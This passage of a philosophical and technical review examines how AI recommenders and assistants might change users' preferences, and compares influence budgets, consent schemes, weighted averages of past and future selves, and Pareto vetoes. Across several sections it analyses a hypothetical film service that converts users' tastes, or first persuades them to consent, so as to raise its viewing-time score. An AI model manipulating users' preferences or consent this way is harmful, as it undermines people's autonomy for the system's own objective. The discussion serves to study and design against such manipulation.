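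Ammann's test differs somewhat from the view that people should judge their own changes, because Ammann would call Elsa's change illegitimate even if she is delighted with it. The two ideas are compatible if the test is a default that people can waive. Alice waived it when she told her assistant to refuse her later requests for fast food, which gave up some of her power to change course. A rule that always preserved that power would have forbidden the arrangement she wanted.

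### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran's influence budget is part of a larger scheme they call Constructive Alignment. It starts from three axioms: preferences are layered, from passing urges through practical goals and identity to abstract values; they change over time; and people construct them partly through interaction, including with AI. The system tries to increase the person's well-being, which it can only estimate, subject to five limits that Kanwal and Tran call meta-preferences.

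| Meta-preference | What the system must limit or protect |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between layers, such as long hours that undermine the family life they pay for |
| Reflective endorsement | The person's dissatisfaction, at the end, with the course that events took |
| Bounded influence | The distance between her preferences and a reference course |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences |
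| Empowerment under uncertainty | Her future options, when the system is unsure what she wants |

Bounded influence is the budget itself. In symbols, with $\pi$ for the system's policy and $\pi_0$ for the baseline policy that sets the reference course, the distance at time $t$ is

$$\Delta(t) = d\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\bigr)$$

and the system must satisfy

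$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta(t) \le B, \qquad \Delta(t) \le \delta_{\max} \text{ at every } t$$

The cap $\delta_{\max}$ limits how far a person may move from the reference course, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on speed. $\Delta(t)$ is the whole distance from that course at time $t$, so the cap applies however slowly she moves. Suppose 0 stands for a taste for documentaries and 1 for a taste for comedies. A cap of 0.5 would let the film service move a documentary-lover halfway in one evening but would never let it convert her completely. To limit speed, the cap would have to apply to the change in $\Delta$ from one step to the next.

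The budget $B$ also counts a lasting change again at every step. If the service converts her in equal steps over the first 20 evenings, the distances add up to 10.5, and each later evening adds 1, for a total of 90.5 after 100 evenings. If it converts her during the last 20 evenings instead, the total is 10.5. Designers who want to protect people from permanent changes may like the higher total for the early conversion, but the same sum would count against a student who learned to love algebra and kept loving it, unless the reference course included a good teacher.

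The larger problem for this view is that nobody asks the user. Designers choose the five limits and how tight to make them, which Kanwal and Tran describe as normative choices. These choices amount to informed guesses about what people would accept, and they probably won't fit everyone. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that 18% of respondents opposed AI that argues for a position and tries to influence users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions. That finding doesn't establish that the other 82% would welcome such influence. A system faithful to this view would let each person set her own $B$, or at least choose among a few plain descriptions of it.

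### Working on the person who gives permission

A system that needs permission to change someone's preferences has an incentive to get that permission. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could first change a user's meta-preferences, meaning her preferences about her own preferences, and then change her tastes with her approval. They leave open how easy this would be.

The film service that scores viewing time illustrates the incentive. Over 200 evenings, converting a documentary-lover scores 216 and leaving her alone scores 200. Suppose the service needs her consent to convert her and she would refuse at first, but it can persuade her with programmes about the joys of broadening one's tastes, which score zero. If the persuasion takes $n$ evenings, the total is 1.2(180 − $n$), which exceeds 200 as long as $n$ is no more than 13. Over 1,000 evenings, the service could spend 146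 evenings on persuasion and still score more than by leaving her alone.

The best reply is to protect her answer as others have proposed to protect her tastes. The service asks before it recommends anything, and its designers treat her meta-preferences as delicate in Farquhar and colleagues' sense, so that it gets no credit for results it achieves by altering them. That removes the incentive for the persuasion campaign. But ordinary recommendations may still change her meta-preferences as a side effect, and sometimes they should. Brown imagines Hao, a bisexual man in a long marriage to a woman, whose feed fills with material for LGBTQ+ people. It prompts him to think about his bisexuality and to want to explore it. Brown regards this as a gain in self-understanding, although Hao may be wrong about why he sees the material, since the reason could simply be where he lives. A service that held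 him to his earlier answer would lock in his meta-preferences.

Hao could have asked in advance for a chance to revise his answer every year, which makes a recorded meta-preference less confining than a recorded taste. But the service would then have to respect his preference about revising his meta-preferences, which it could also influence. Ashton and Franklin allow any number of such levels. Adding levels makes manipulation more laborious, but the system could still influence every one of them. The reply therefore works against deliberate persuasion but doesn't guarantee that the person's judgment is independent.

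### People who are glad because they changed

After his conversion, Bob would say he is glad of it. Reflective endorsement in Kanwal and Tran's scheme would count this in the system's favour, since it relies on the preferences the person has at the end. Epistemic integrity might still protect Bob, because conspiracy theories usually involve factual errors, but it wouldn't protect the documentary-lover, who can come to love comedies without believing anything false.

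It may not take much influence to produce this kind of endorsement. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, cite an experiment in which Hall, Johansson and Strandberg secretly altered the record of what participants had said they preferred. Participants often shifted their views to match the false record. Similarly, if a service tells a user "you've grown to love comedies" and asks whether she is happy about it, the statement itself may influence her answer.

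A defender of this view can require permission before the change as well as approval after it. Natural Bob would refuse permission, and so would a documentary-lover who valued her taste. Approval afterwards matters too, because Derek would have agreed to become a poet and then regretted it. The service would have to predict that regret and take it into account.

This reply works, but it gives up some good changes. For example, a person who sees no point in poetry and refuses all help with it gets none, even if they would have been grateful for that help ten years later. That loss seems reasonable for adults using film services, but it is harder to accept for children, whose parents and teachers rarely wait for their consent.

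### Permission for an unfamiliar taste

Asking beforehand also has a weakness, because the documentary-lover has never loved comedies and may have little idea what she is agreeing to. Philosophers who write about transformative experience doubt that anyone can fully assess such a change in advance. Ashton and Franklin's consent scheme also requires the service to predict how each recommendation will change a user's preferences, which it may not be able to do. They compare the scheme to film classification, but a film's rating warns people about its contents, not its effect on their tastes.

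She could ask people like her who have already changed. Brown defends this sort of reasoning for large decisions, such as whether to have a child, where it makes sense to ask how similar people feel about being parents. When a service induces a change in taste, this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the reports come from people the service has already changed. A thousand contented comedy-lovers may show only that the service succeeded in changing their tastes.

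A better reply is to ask her about the methods used to change her preferences. She can't easily imagine loving comedies, but she knows what it is like when someone flatters her, nags her or hides the alternatives. She can sensibly answer "May we show you nothing but comedies for three weeks if we expect you to come to like them?" She can also ask the service to warn her, to keep some documentaries on the list, and to stop when she says so. The participants in the screen-time experiment made a similar judgment about a habit they knew well. This reply works for questions about how a preference changes. If she would accept any method and wants to know whether the new preference is worth having, her answer is still poorly informed.

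### What the extra question is worth

On this view, the question about acceptable change has to come before the question about taste, because it determines how much the taste answer is worth. In the film-service example, the taste answer is worth 40 if the service scores a user by her original preferences and 8 if it scores her by her preferences each evening. Suppose a fraction $g$ of users, of both tastes, wouldn't mind the service changing their preferences, and the service scores those users by their preferences each evening and everyone else by their original ones.

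If the service asks only about taste and follows the answers, every user gets 100, or 90 after subtracting 10 for the burden of the question. If it first asks whether users permit change, it can skip the taste question for those who do, who then average 92. It still asks the others about taste, and they get 90. If $g$ is the share of users who permit change, the extra question raises the average by 2$g$, before subtracting its own burden. When half the users permit change, the gain is 1.

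People will find "Which changes in yourself would you accept?" harder to answer than "Comedies or documentaries?" Suppose the harder question is worth the effort only if its answer settles at least twenty choices of this size. One answer might settle that many at once if it covers films, music, news and shopping, or over several years if it covers only films. A service that can't use the answer for that many choices loses little by asking about taste instead and behaving as though nobody had given it permission to change their preferences.

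The question is worth more when it uncovers a change the user wants. Suppose one user in ten loves comedies but wishes she loved documentaries, would value the new taste at 100, and would need 20 mismatched evenings to acquire it. Finding this out is worth 0.1 × (100 − 20) = 8, so three such wishes would be enough to justify asking. The 100 is arbitrary, but her viewing history would not reveal the wish.

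### Whether the answers last

This amortization assumes that people's views about acceptable change last longer than their tastes. Ashton and Franklin, citing the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, say they do. They give the example of a fast-food restaurant, which may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, but they offer no measurements. Kanwal and Tran cite a good deal of psychological research on how abstract values and people's sense of identity persist, and evidence that priorities shift with age. But a person's values could stay the same for decades while she changed her mind several times about whether an app should be allowed to influence her.

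The screen-time limits are more relevant, since participants kept them for weeks. But a limit is easier to keep when the phone enforces it.

Evidence from moral judgments is less encouraging. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the comparisons within and across sessions over up to two weeks. The 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions changed their answers about 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. They were least consistent when each patient had several advantages over the other. Some participants seemed to simplify their reasoning over time, while others varied more or less at random. Keswani and colleagues argue that a system should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from fatigue.

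Choosing between strangers who need a kidney is a different task from deciding how an app may change one's own tastes. Still, people's answers about kidneys were unstable even though the subject is serious. Questions about acceptable change also involve hard trade-offs, between enjoyment and self-respect or between novelty and control, so they may well resemble the comparisons on which people wavered most. None of these studies asked the same people twice which changes they would accept. A service that relies on one answer for twenty choices would need to know whether that answer is stable.

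## The view that every earlier and later self counts

A person's answer about which changes are acceptable still comes from one moment, and next year she may answer differently. One response is to give no single moment the final say. On this view, what philosophers call her past, present and future selves each have some claim on the decision. Tonight's film matters to the woman who answered the service's question, to the woman watching now, and to the woman she will be by the hundredth evening.

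In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a short Cardiff University piece for general readers, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew compares considering one's past and future selves to a moral duty. His present decisions affect his future selves, so he thinks he should take their values into account, though he may give his current values a bit more weight. His past selves may also have a claim on him if they made sacrifices that put him where he is now.

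*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) also gives examples in which a person's preferences at a single time are a poor basis for a decision. Fernando can bind himself now to give a tenth of his pension to charity after he retires. He would like to, but he knows that once retired he will want the money to go to his children. If only his present preferences count, he can commit the money regardless of what he will want then. Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. Waiting three months removes the risk. Yet if she doesn't wait, she will probably love her child so much that she would not prefer to have had a different, healthy one. Hardly anyone would call this a good reason not to wait, so her future preferences shouldn't settle the decision alone either.

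### Desires that have gone

Much of this debate starts from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Carroll and colleagues summarize two theories from it. Under the self-interest theory, a person should do what will be best for her in the long run, even if it conflicts with what she wants now. Under the present-aim theory, her present aims should guide her, and her future aims get no special weight. Parfit had argued in 1982 that nobody can assess a life from outside time, because every assessment is made at a particular time.

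His best-known case is a young Russian socialist who will inherit a fortune from his aristocratic relatives and fears that wealth will make him lose his ideals. He tells his wife that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist. He regards the rich conservative he may become as somebody else, not as a later self with a claim on him.

Past desires raise the opposite difficulty. Pettigrew's Blandine wanted for years to play in a band, but she has lost interest in music and now wants to study particle physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join their band and a university offers her a place. If every year of wanting counted equally, she might have to join the band, which seems absurd. She can say that her old wish assumed she would still care about music. By the sixtieth evening, the documentary-lover can say the same of her original answer. The cases differ, though,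 because Blandine's friends did not cause her to lose interest in music to make her easier to please.

### Lives that nobody can preview

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) questions whether people can take account of their future selves at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains the two kinds of change Paul has in mind. An experience is epistemically transformative if only having it can teach someone what it is like, as with a first taste of Vegemite. It is personally transformative if it changes someone's core preferences or goals. Paul's main example, becoming a parent, is both.

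Paul starts from the premise that choosing by expected utility requires assigning a value to each outcome. The value of being a parent depends largely on what it is like, which a childless person can't know, so she can't assign that value. Paul thinks statistics about other parents don't solve the problem, because they are too coarse and a choice based on them would not be authentically hers. Paul suggests that she instead ask how much she wants to discover what being a parent is like. Strohmaier and Messerli object that this makes the choice inauthentic by Paul's own standard, since it no longer involves imagining life as a parent from the inside.

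Other philosophers reply that someone can know how good an experience is without knowing what it is like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a box that everyone enjoys looking into, although nobody can describe what they saw. It would be reasonable to look. Pettigrew applies the idea to parenthood by treating its unknown utility as one more uncertainty. If 40% of similar people put the value of having children at 2 and 60% put it at 4, the expected value is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2. Sarah Moss answers that a person can gain knowledge from such figures only if she can rule out belonging to some group with different odds. Some evidence also counts against Paul's premise. Strohmaier and Messerli report a comparison by Mathony and Messerli, who found that people mispredict their future happiness about as often for ordinary experiences as for transformative ones.

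A film service has only the statistical method, since it can't imagine what it is like to have a taste. That method is probably good enough for recommending comedies. But if Paul is right about parenthood, an assistant that steers someone towards having a child is making a choice that even that person could make authentically only in a special way.

### A weighted average of selves

Pettigrew's own solution treats a person's selves like members of a group whose views need combining. If $u_i$ is the utility function of self $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is that self's weight, the overall utility of an outcome $o$ is

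$$U(o) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, u_i(o), \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

The person then chooses the act with the highest expected overall utility. Strohmaier and Messerli illustrate this with Anne, the traveller who once dreamed of having a family and expects that a child would change her mind. They give her past self a weight of 0.1, her present self 0.6 and her future self 0.3.

| Self | Weight | Settling down | Travelling |
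|---|---|---|---|
| Past | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |
| Present | 0.6 | 1 | 2 |
| Future | 0.3 | 2 | 1 |
| Weighted average | | 1.4 | 1.6 |

Anne should therefore travel. But suppose there are two people she might become, the weight given to the future is split equally between them, and the second values settling down at 5. The average for settling down then rises to 1.85, while the average for travelling stays at 1.6, so Anne should settle down and have the child.

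The University of Bristol's summary of Pettigrew's project compares this averaging to combining climate scientists' judgments about future sea level. The comparison helps explain the arithmetic but does less to justify it. Climate scientists are estimating the same quantity, and averaging tends to cancel their errors, but Anne's selves want different things and may not be making errors about anything.

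Paul objected in 2022 that Pettigrew's method treats a person's future selves as third parties, when the difficulty is how to regard them as oneself. This objection has some force when a person uses the method to decide about her own life, but much less when a film service or an assistant uses it, because either one is a third party to all of its user's selves.

### Where the weights come from

Pettigrew thinks rationality alone places few strict limits on the weights, so he asks which weights are reasonable. Strohmaier and Messerli describe three considerations he uses. A past self earns weight by making sacrifices that benefit the present self, as when Anne saved for years to afford a child. Shared memories and beliefs also connect selves, and weaker connections justify giving less weight to a distant future self. Finally, a self gets more weight if its values are close to the present self's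 values. For example, a student who despises money but studies business because he expects to care about money later is likely to feel alienated from his own choice.

Giving more weight to selves whose values resemble the user's present ones would offer some protection, because a very different taste would count for little. It would also give less weight to selves whom experience has improved. The pianist is glad of her lessons ten years later, but her later view would get little weight because her values have changed so much.

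The weights also bring moral questions into a theory of rational choice. Strohmaier and Messerli ask whether Anne must work out her ethical obligations to her future self before she can choose rationally, and whether someone who doesn't believe in moral facts could choose rationally at all. They also ask whether Anne's future preferences would count twice, since a person's present preferences may already include his later ones. Someone who expects to want to retire and go fishing, for example, may already have started saving for it. They answer that people sometimes resent what they expect to want, and may even save less to frustrate it. Carroll and colleagues have a similar worry about Bob, whose present scores may already reflect how much he cares about being a happy conspiracy theorist.

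When weights depend on the present moment, reassessing them at each decision can also produce inconsistent plans, as Carroll and colleagues point out. On the first evening, the documentary-lover's taste belongs to her present self and might get a weight of 0.6, as Anne's does. If the service converts her anyway, then by the sixtieth evening the same taste belongs to a past self with a weight of perhaps 0.1. A service that recalculates would then have little reason to undo the conversion, even though its earlier calculation weighed against it. Pettigrew, discussing people who discount their future, maintains that someone whom others can exploit through such inconsistency need not be irrational. Even so, a company that profits from the conversion shouldn't be the one recalculating the weights.

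### One scale for different selves

The average also requires all of a person's selves to use the same scale, and ordinary utility theory doesn't provide one. Utilities show how strongly someone prefers one outcome to another relative to her other preferences. Halving all her utilities doesn't change those preferences.

Halving one self's ratings can still reverse the result for Anne. Suppose the second future Anne rates settling down at 2.5 instead of 5 and travelling at 0.5 instead of 1. She still prefers settling down by a factor of five, but the overall averages are now 1.475 for settling down and 1.525 for travelling, so Anne should travel even though none of her selves has changed her mind.

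Pettigrew argues that comparisons between selves are defensible because a future self knows much more about a past self's mind than anyone knows about a friend's. He also proposes a way to match intervals on one self's scale to intervals on another's. The second objection Paul raised in 2022 was that these comparisons may not be meaningful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare, which suggests that such comparisons are at least difficult. The film-service example avoids the problem by assuming that a matched film scores 1 for every taste. A real service that used viewing time or star ratings as its scale would favour whichever self watches longer or rates more generously.

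### The selves that a choice creates

Suppose the film service gives a user's first self a weight of $w$ and her last self the remaining $1-w$. By first preferences the answer to its question is worth 40, and by last preferences it is worth 0, so altogether it is worth

$$40w + 0 \times (1-w) = 40w$$

Asking costs 10, so the service should ask when $w$ exceeds one quarter. If the designer thinks the two selves deserve equal weight, asking has a value of 20, so the service should ask.

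Weighting every evening equally sets $w$ at 0.2, because a documentary-lover who isn't asked keeps her old taste for only 20 of the 100 evenings. The answer is then worth 8, as it was under present preferences, so the service doesn't ask. The service can again lower that value by weakening the old taste faster. Fixing the weights before the service starts would prevent it from doing so.

Fixed weights don't settle which selves count, because the service's choice determines which selves will exist. The value of 40$w$ depends on the assumption that each last self judges only the history she lived through. This agrees with Krister Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), which, according to Carroll and colleagues, considers how the people we could become would evaluate the worlds they are in. Pettigrew similarly doesn't let the values a person would have in one possible life affect the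 worth of another. Anne's table leaves out this restriction, since it includes the future mother's score for a life of travelling. Rachael Briggs proposes giving the preferences a person actually comes to have priority over those she would have had, without favouring her present ones.

Now suppose the comedy-lover whom the service could create judges both histories. By her taste, acting on the answer loses 40, so its total value is 40$w$ − 40(1 − $w$) = 80$w$ − 40. Asking is then worthwhile only when $w$ exceeds five eighths. For weights between one quarter and five eighths, the decision depends on whether her taste counts in judging the history in which she never exists.

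It seems odd to give her one, but leaving her out also has a drawback. If each self judges only her own life, a system can gain by creating selves who are easy to please. Pettigrew's Aneri faces a mild version of this problem when she chooses between training as a police officer and working in conservation. Police work would gradually make her value conformity more, and would then suit her new values very slightly better than conservation suits her present ones. It isn't obvious that this slight advantage is a reason to join the police.

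The effect is larger for Bob. If each self judges only his own life, doing nothing scores 10 a step, because natural Bob is the only one who exists. Showing the content scores −100$w$ + 100(1 − $w$), which is higher whenever natural Bob's weight is below 0.45. Diana's numbers are the same, so a designer who wants the AI trainer to get her off the couch, but doesn't want Bob shown the content, has to give tired Diana a weight below 0.45 and natural Bob a weight above it. That may be the right judgment about both of them, but the designer has to make it before choosing weights to match.

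### Requiring every self to agree

Carroll and colleagues propose a rule that needs neither weights nor a common scale. Let $EU_\theta(\pi)$ be the expected total of policy $\pi$ when the preferences of state $\theta$ score every step. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta$$

where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing and a state is reachable if some policy could bring it about. Doing nothing always passes, so the rule has a second part. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that is *Pareto efficient*, which means that no other passing policy is better by one state's preferences and at least as good by all the others. Carroll and colleagues call the combination ParetoUD.

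Their example of a policy that passes involves Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher. An AI system can persuade Taylor to do either. Taylor would prefer cooking if she became a cook and teaching if she became a teacher, and she likes both equally while undecided. But all three selves think staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career. It doesn't need to know whether the cook would be happier than the teacher, because each self compares outcomes only on her own scale.

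The rule also blocks the policy that maximizes real-time satisfaction for the woman who always preferred, by 5 points, that the system leave her alone, because both of her selves would reject it. A weighted average of their scores would also rule it out, as long as the same selves score both policies and their weights stay fixed.

Agreement is much rarer when a system can change what someone wants. Each piece of conspiracy content lowers natural Bob's total by 110 compared with doing nothing, so he vetoes any policy that includes even one. Each extra state that a system could bring about, even one that only a terrible policy would produce, adds another condition for policies to meet. In four of the five examples that Carroll and colleagues tabulate, the rule recommends the equivalent of doing nothing.

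Charlie is the exception. The rule lets the assistant frighten him into drinking the two units of water he originally wanted. Anxious Charlie aims for three, but he too prefers two to one because two is closer to his target. The rule protects each self from a worse outcome by his own standards, but Charlie can still become a self who is harder to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues say this result is hard to assess, which seems fair.

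### What the veto does to the film service

Suppose that if the film service did nothing, the user would watch 50 comedies and 50 documentaries, which scores 50 by either taste. A user who loves documentaries has two reachable tastes, because the service could convert her to comedies. If it shows her $n$ documentaries, the total is $n$ by the taste she has and 100 − $n$ by the taste she could acquire. The rule requires both totals to be at least 50, the score if the service does nothing, so $n$ must be exactly 50. She can't have more than half documentaries, even though she has asked for them and nobody has changed her taste, because the rule also counts a taste for comedies that she doesn't have.

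Asking the question also fails. Answering it subtracts 10 from her total and can't improve her schedule, so she ends with 40 by either taste. Comedy-lovers, who have only one reachable taste, would gain from being asked, because they would get 100 comedies and end with 90. But the service can't tell the two groups apart beforehand, so it can't ask anyone if its guarantee must hold for every user.

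If doing nothing means showing a blank screen instead, doing nothing scores 0 by either taste, and the veto protects hardly anyone. For example, showing a documentary-lover 100 comedies without asking also scores 0 by her original taste, so the veto allows it.

A narrower veto works better here. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) considers when a government may legitimately nudge its citizens. Because a nudge may produce the approval that follows it, he proposes, as Carroll and colleagues report, that people should judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. They make each judgment using overall values that give some weight to the values they hold at other times. Carroll and colleagues say their own condition generalizes this test to AI policies with many steps.

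The generalization counts every self the person could become. If only the selves before and after the policy count, the documentary-lover can have her 100 documentaries, because she loves them throughout. Without asking, the service would still have to show everyone half of each kind, for an average of 50. If it asks, everyone gets 100. The question is therefore worth 50, more than under any other view. The burden of answering reduces each user's total to 90, still well above the 50 from doing nothing.

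But the narrower veto doesn't protect Bob if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system meets him. He approves of the content both before and after, unless his overall values give enough weight to the natural Bob he would otherwise become. The wider rule lets natural Bob veto the content, because Bob would become him again if the system did nothing. Counting selves who may never exist therefore protects Bob from lock-in, but it also keeps the documentary-lover from getting her films.

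### Weights against vetoes

A weighted average can sacrifice one self to another. With $w$ below one quarter, the film service doesn't ask, and a documentary-lover gets nothing she wanted at the start. A defender can say that any decision on behalf of a group can sacrifice one member to another, and that people make such sacrifices whenever they study for an exam or save for old age. The comparison is fair when the person makes the sacrifice herself, but weaker when a company makes it for her and benefits.

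A veto prevents such sacrifices only when a self rates the policy below inaction. Converted Bob scores doing nothing at −100 a step, yet he can't veto it. Energized Diana likewise can't veto being left on the couch, though tired Diana can veto every nudge. The rule protects people from what a system does to them but not from what it fails to do, which seems right for a film service and harder to defend for a therapist. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is very conservative, and suggest that if no helpful policy passes, the designers should reconsider building the system.

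Designers could combine the two methods by letting a veto remove some policies and then using weights to choose among the rest. Carroll and colleagues suggest that methods from social choice theory, the study of group decisions, could share the gains fairly among a person's selves, which would allow such a combination. It would help Taylor, who has two acceptable careers to choose between. It would not help Diana, because the veto removes every policy except leaving her alone.

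Pettigrew has since taken the problem beyond rational choice. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021), he argues that theories of autonomy have hardly considered changing preferences. This omission matters for Diana because tired Diana can appeal to her autonomy when she refuses the nudge, and energized Diana can also appeal to it when she wishes somebody had ignored the refusal.

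## The view that preferences are formed in the asking

Weighing a person's earlier and later selves against each other makes sense only if each already wants something, but people often don't form a preference until someone asks. Suppose a new user of the film service has never considered whether she prefers comedies or documentaries. She is asked to choose, remembers a good programme about octopuses, and answers "documentaries". If she had enjoyed a comedy with friends the night before, she would have answered "comedies". The service then plans 100 evenings around a preference she formed only when it asked.

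If many users are like her, they have no preferences before the system asks, so their first answers can't have authority as original preferences, and a no-system baseline has nothing to preserve. On this view, designers should ask whether their questions help people form good preferences, much as we judge a shop assistant by whether customers leave with boots that suit them.

### Constructed preferences

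The idea comes from psychology. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, draws on two decades of research to argue that people often construct their preferences when asked about them, instead of revealing ones they already had. Much of the evidence consists of preference reversals, in which two ways of asking that should produce the same ranking produce different ones. For example, someone may choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over a bet with a small chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second bet. This reversal between choosing and pricing is also the standard example in Lichtenstein and Slovic's edited book, *The Construction of Preference*. Slovic asks in what sense preferences exist if the ranking depends on the method of asking.

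The view is more plausible in a moderate form, in which people have fairly firm general wants and work out the details when a decision requires them. Reversals don't show that people want nothing in particular, since hardly any way of asking would make them prefer losing a bet to winning it.

Those details may not last. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that people's preferences change while they are making a decision, but that the changes had faded a week later in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. If the film service's answers were useful for only a week, each would add 7 × 0.4 = 2.8, far less than the 10 that asking subtracts. But the experiments also give some support to the view that people have original preferences, because their preferences returned to what they had been before the decision.

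### What asking does to behaviour

Asking people about something they might do can make them more likely to do it, which psychologists call the question-behaviour effect. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) describes a study in which researchers asked students whether they intended to exercise. Two months later, 26% of them reported exercising, compared with 14% of students who hadn't answered the question.

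Most effects are much smaller. Wood and colleagues combined 116 published tests, with about 55,000 participants, and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. If we picked at random one person who had answered such a question and one who hadn't, the first would do more of the behaviour about 57 times in 100. Studies that find an effect are more likely to be published, and correcting for this lowered the average to 0.15. Before this correction, the average was 0.34 for consumer choices and 0.17 for all studies outside the laboratory. There was no clear effect on risky or undesirable behaviour.

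Trials with stricter methods give more reason for doubt. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) combined 43 randomized trials with more than 104,000 participants and found an effect of only 0.06. In the six preregistered trials, the effect was −0.02, indistinguishable from zero. Miles and colleagues still think the effect is probably real, but they accept that selective publication may have produced it. Their review covers only health, so it doesn't refute the higher figure for consumer choices. But that figure comes from 21 tests and might well shrink in stricter trials too.

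Even a large effect on behaviour wouldn't prove that questions create preferences. A question about exercise may remind people that they already approve of exercise. Wood and colleagues found little support for this explanation or for the alternatives, so the mechanism is unknown. Questions can also affect feelings. *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement* reports randomized studies in which people who filled in questionnaires about the consequences of illness said they were more anxious than people who hadn't.

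A single question about films therefore probably has little effect on what someone watches. A longer conversation could have a much larger effect, because the system also supplies examples, explanations and options.

### Agents that help shoppers

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that shopping agents wrongly treat every customer as an expert. Someone buying her first hiking boots may not know that tread depth affects where she can walk safely, so asking her what depth she wants is no use.

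One classification divides a product's features by what a shopper needs to form a preference. For "search" features, such as price, a question is enough. "Experience" features require examples, because people know what they like only when they see it. "Credence" features, such as fabric when the shopper knows neither option, require an explanation. The same feature can belong to different groups for different people.

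To test this, Saracay and colleagues had 25 people imagine buying a sweater and asked each about ten features. Participants could state a preference, request examples or request an explanation. All 25 requested help with at least one feature. They then stated a preference in 85% of the cases where they had requested examples, and in 75% of those where they had requested an explanation. These figures count any preference a participant wrote down, and don't measure whether the preferences were good or how long they lasted.

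Saracay and colleagues then tested models with simulated shoppers for clothes, films and books. Each shopper has a target item, drawn from records of real people's choices, but is aware of only a few of her preferences about it. The model can talk with her for five turns before recommending five items, and she picks one based on what she has learned. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model since overtaken by newer ones, found the right item 94.3% of the time when it received all the preferences at the start. When it had to help the shopper discover them, she chose the right item only 27.6% of the time. None of the five models tested exceeded 56% on this second task for any kind of product.

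By this evidence, the film service's question looks fairly safe, since every simulated viewer could state a genre preference when asked. But genre was unusual, because only about 9 of the roughly 88 features that mattered to an average viewer needed just a question. About 70, such as whether the film builds tension slowly, needed examples. So people may know whether they want a comedy but still have a lot to work out about which one.

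The test departs from Slovic's idea because the target item determines each shopper's right answers from the start, and the agent only uncovers them. No agent can talk a simulated shopper into wanting a different boot, so the test can measure how well an agent helps shoppers but not whether it would steer them.

### An interview that made people harder to please

Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, tried a longer conversation with real people. They asked 400 Americans to describe a feed they would like to read on the social network Bluesky. About half of them then answered questions from a language model about the feed's purpose, its topics and the qualities they wanted in a post. The others received written advice to consider the same points, then wrote a second description on their own. Everyone then rated 20 posts from each of the two feeds their descriptions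 produced.

Of the people who had the interview, 48% preferred the feed it produced, 29% preferred their first feed and 23% had no preference. Written advice on what to think about made little difference, with 33% preferring the second feed and 28% the first.

One sports fan's first description contained little more than the names of two teams. The interviewer asked whether updates should be strictly factual or could include some excitement. The fan answered "factual", marked this as essential, and later preferred the interview feed because the first feed contained so many opinions. The study cannot show whether the fan had always disliked opinionated posts or whether the question created the dislike.

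The interview also seems to have raised people's standards. Participants who had been through it gave lower ratings to all the posts, including those from the feeds they had described before it. In Popowski and colleagues' statistical model, the interview feeds scored 0.25 higher than the same people's first feeds. But people who had no interview rated their own first feeds 0.31 higher than interviewed people rated theirs. Interviewed people therefore liked their improved feeds about as much as the others liked their first attempts. (Seeing a better feed next to the first one may have lowered some of the ratings, so this comparison is rough.)

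Even if preferences are constructed, we still have to decide which ones should govern, because people can judge the result by the taste they had before the interview or by the one they had after it. The interview was worth having if we judge by the more exacting taste, but it gained roughly nothing if we compare only how much people liked what they got.

Some participants also found their interview feeds repetitive or full of irrelevant posts. The interviewer had no information about which posts were available, so it could help someone form a precise preference that no feed could satisfy.

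### Learning one's tastes from what a service shows

People also find out what they like by trying things, and a service often decides what they try. In *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?*, Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026) model a consumer who has fixed tastes but doesn't know them. Her enjoyment at time $t$ is

$$u_t = \alpha + x_t^\top \beta + \varepsilon_t$$

where $x_t$ lists what she consumes, $\beta$ holds the true value of each item to her, $\alpha$ is a baseline that she knows and $\varepsilon_t$ is random variation. She estimates $\beta$ by finding the values that best fit her past enjoyment, and revises her estimate when an experience is better or worse than she expected.

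More experience doesn't always teach her more. Suppose she thinks a comedy is worth 6 to her and a documentary 2, when both are worth 4. If the service shows her one of each every evening, she expects a total of 8 and, leaving aside random variation, gets 8. Nothing surprises her, so she goes on overrating comedies. If it showed her only a documentary, she would get 4 instead of the 2 she expected, and she would learn from the difference.

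A service that knows about her mistake can preserve it this way. But a service can also slow her learning without knowing her tastes, by repeating the combinations that already dominate her history, which tend to contain the most popular items. It can speed up her learning by separating things she has usually met together. Della Lena and colleagues suggest that recommenders deliberately include some of this variation.

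Della Lena and colleagues' model also offers a rival explanation of the evidence for constructed preferences. Someone with fixed tastes may give shifting and inconsistent valuations because she has experienced things only in combination and can't tell which of them she enjoyed. In that case there is an original preference to protect, although she hasn't found it yet. The model assumes fixed tastes and doesn't test for them, so it can't show how often this explanation is right.

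### The value of working out one's values

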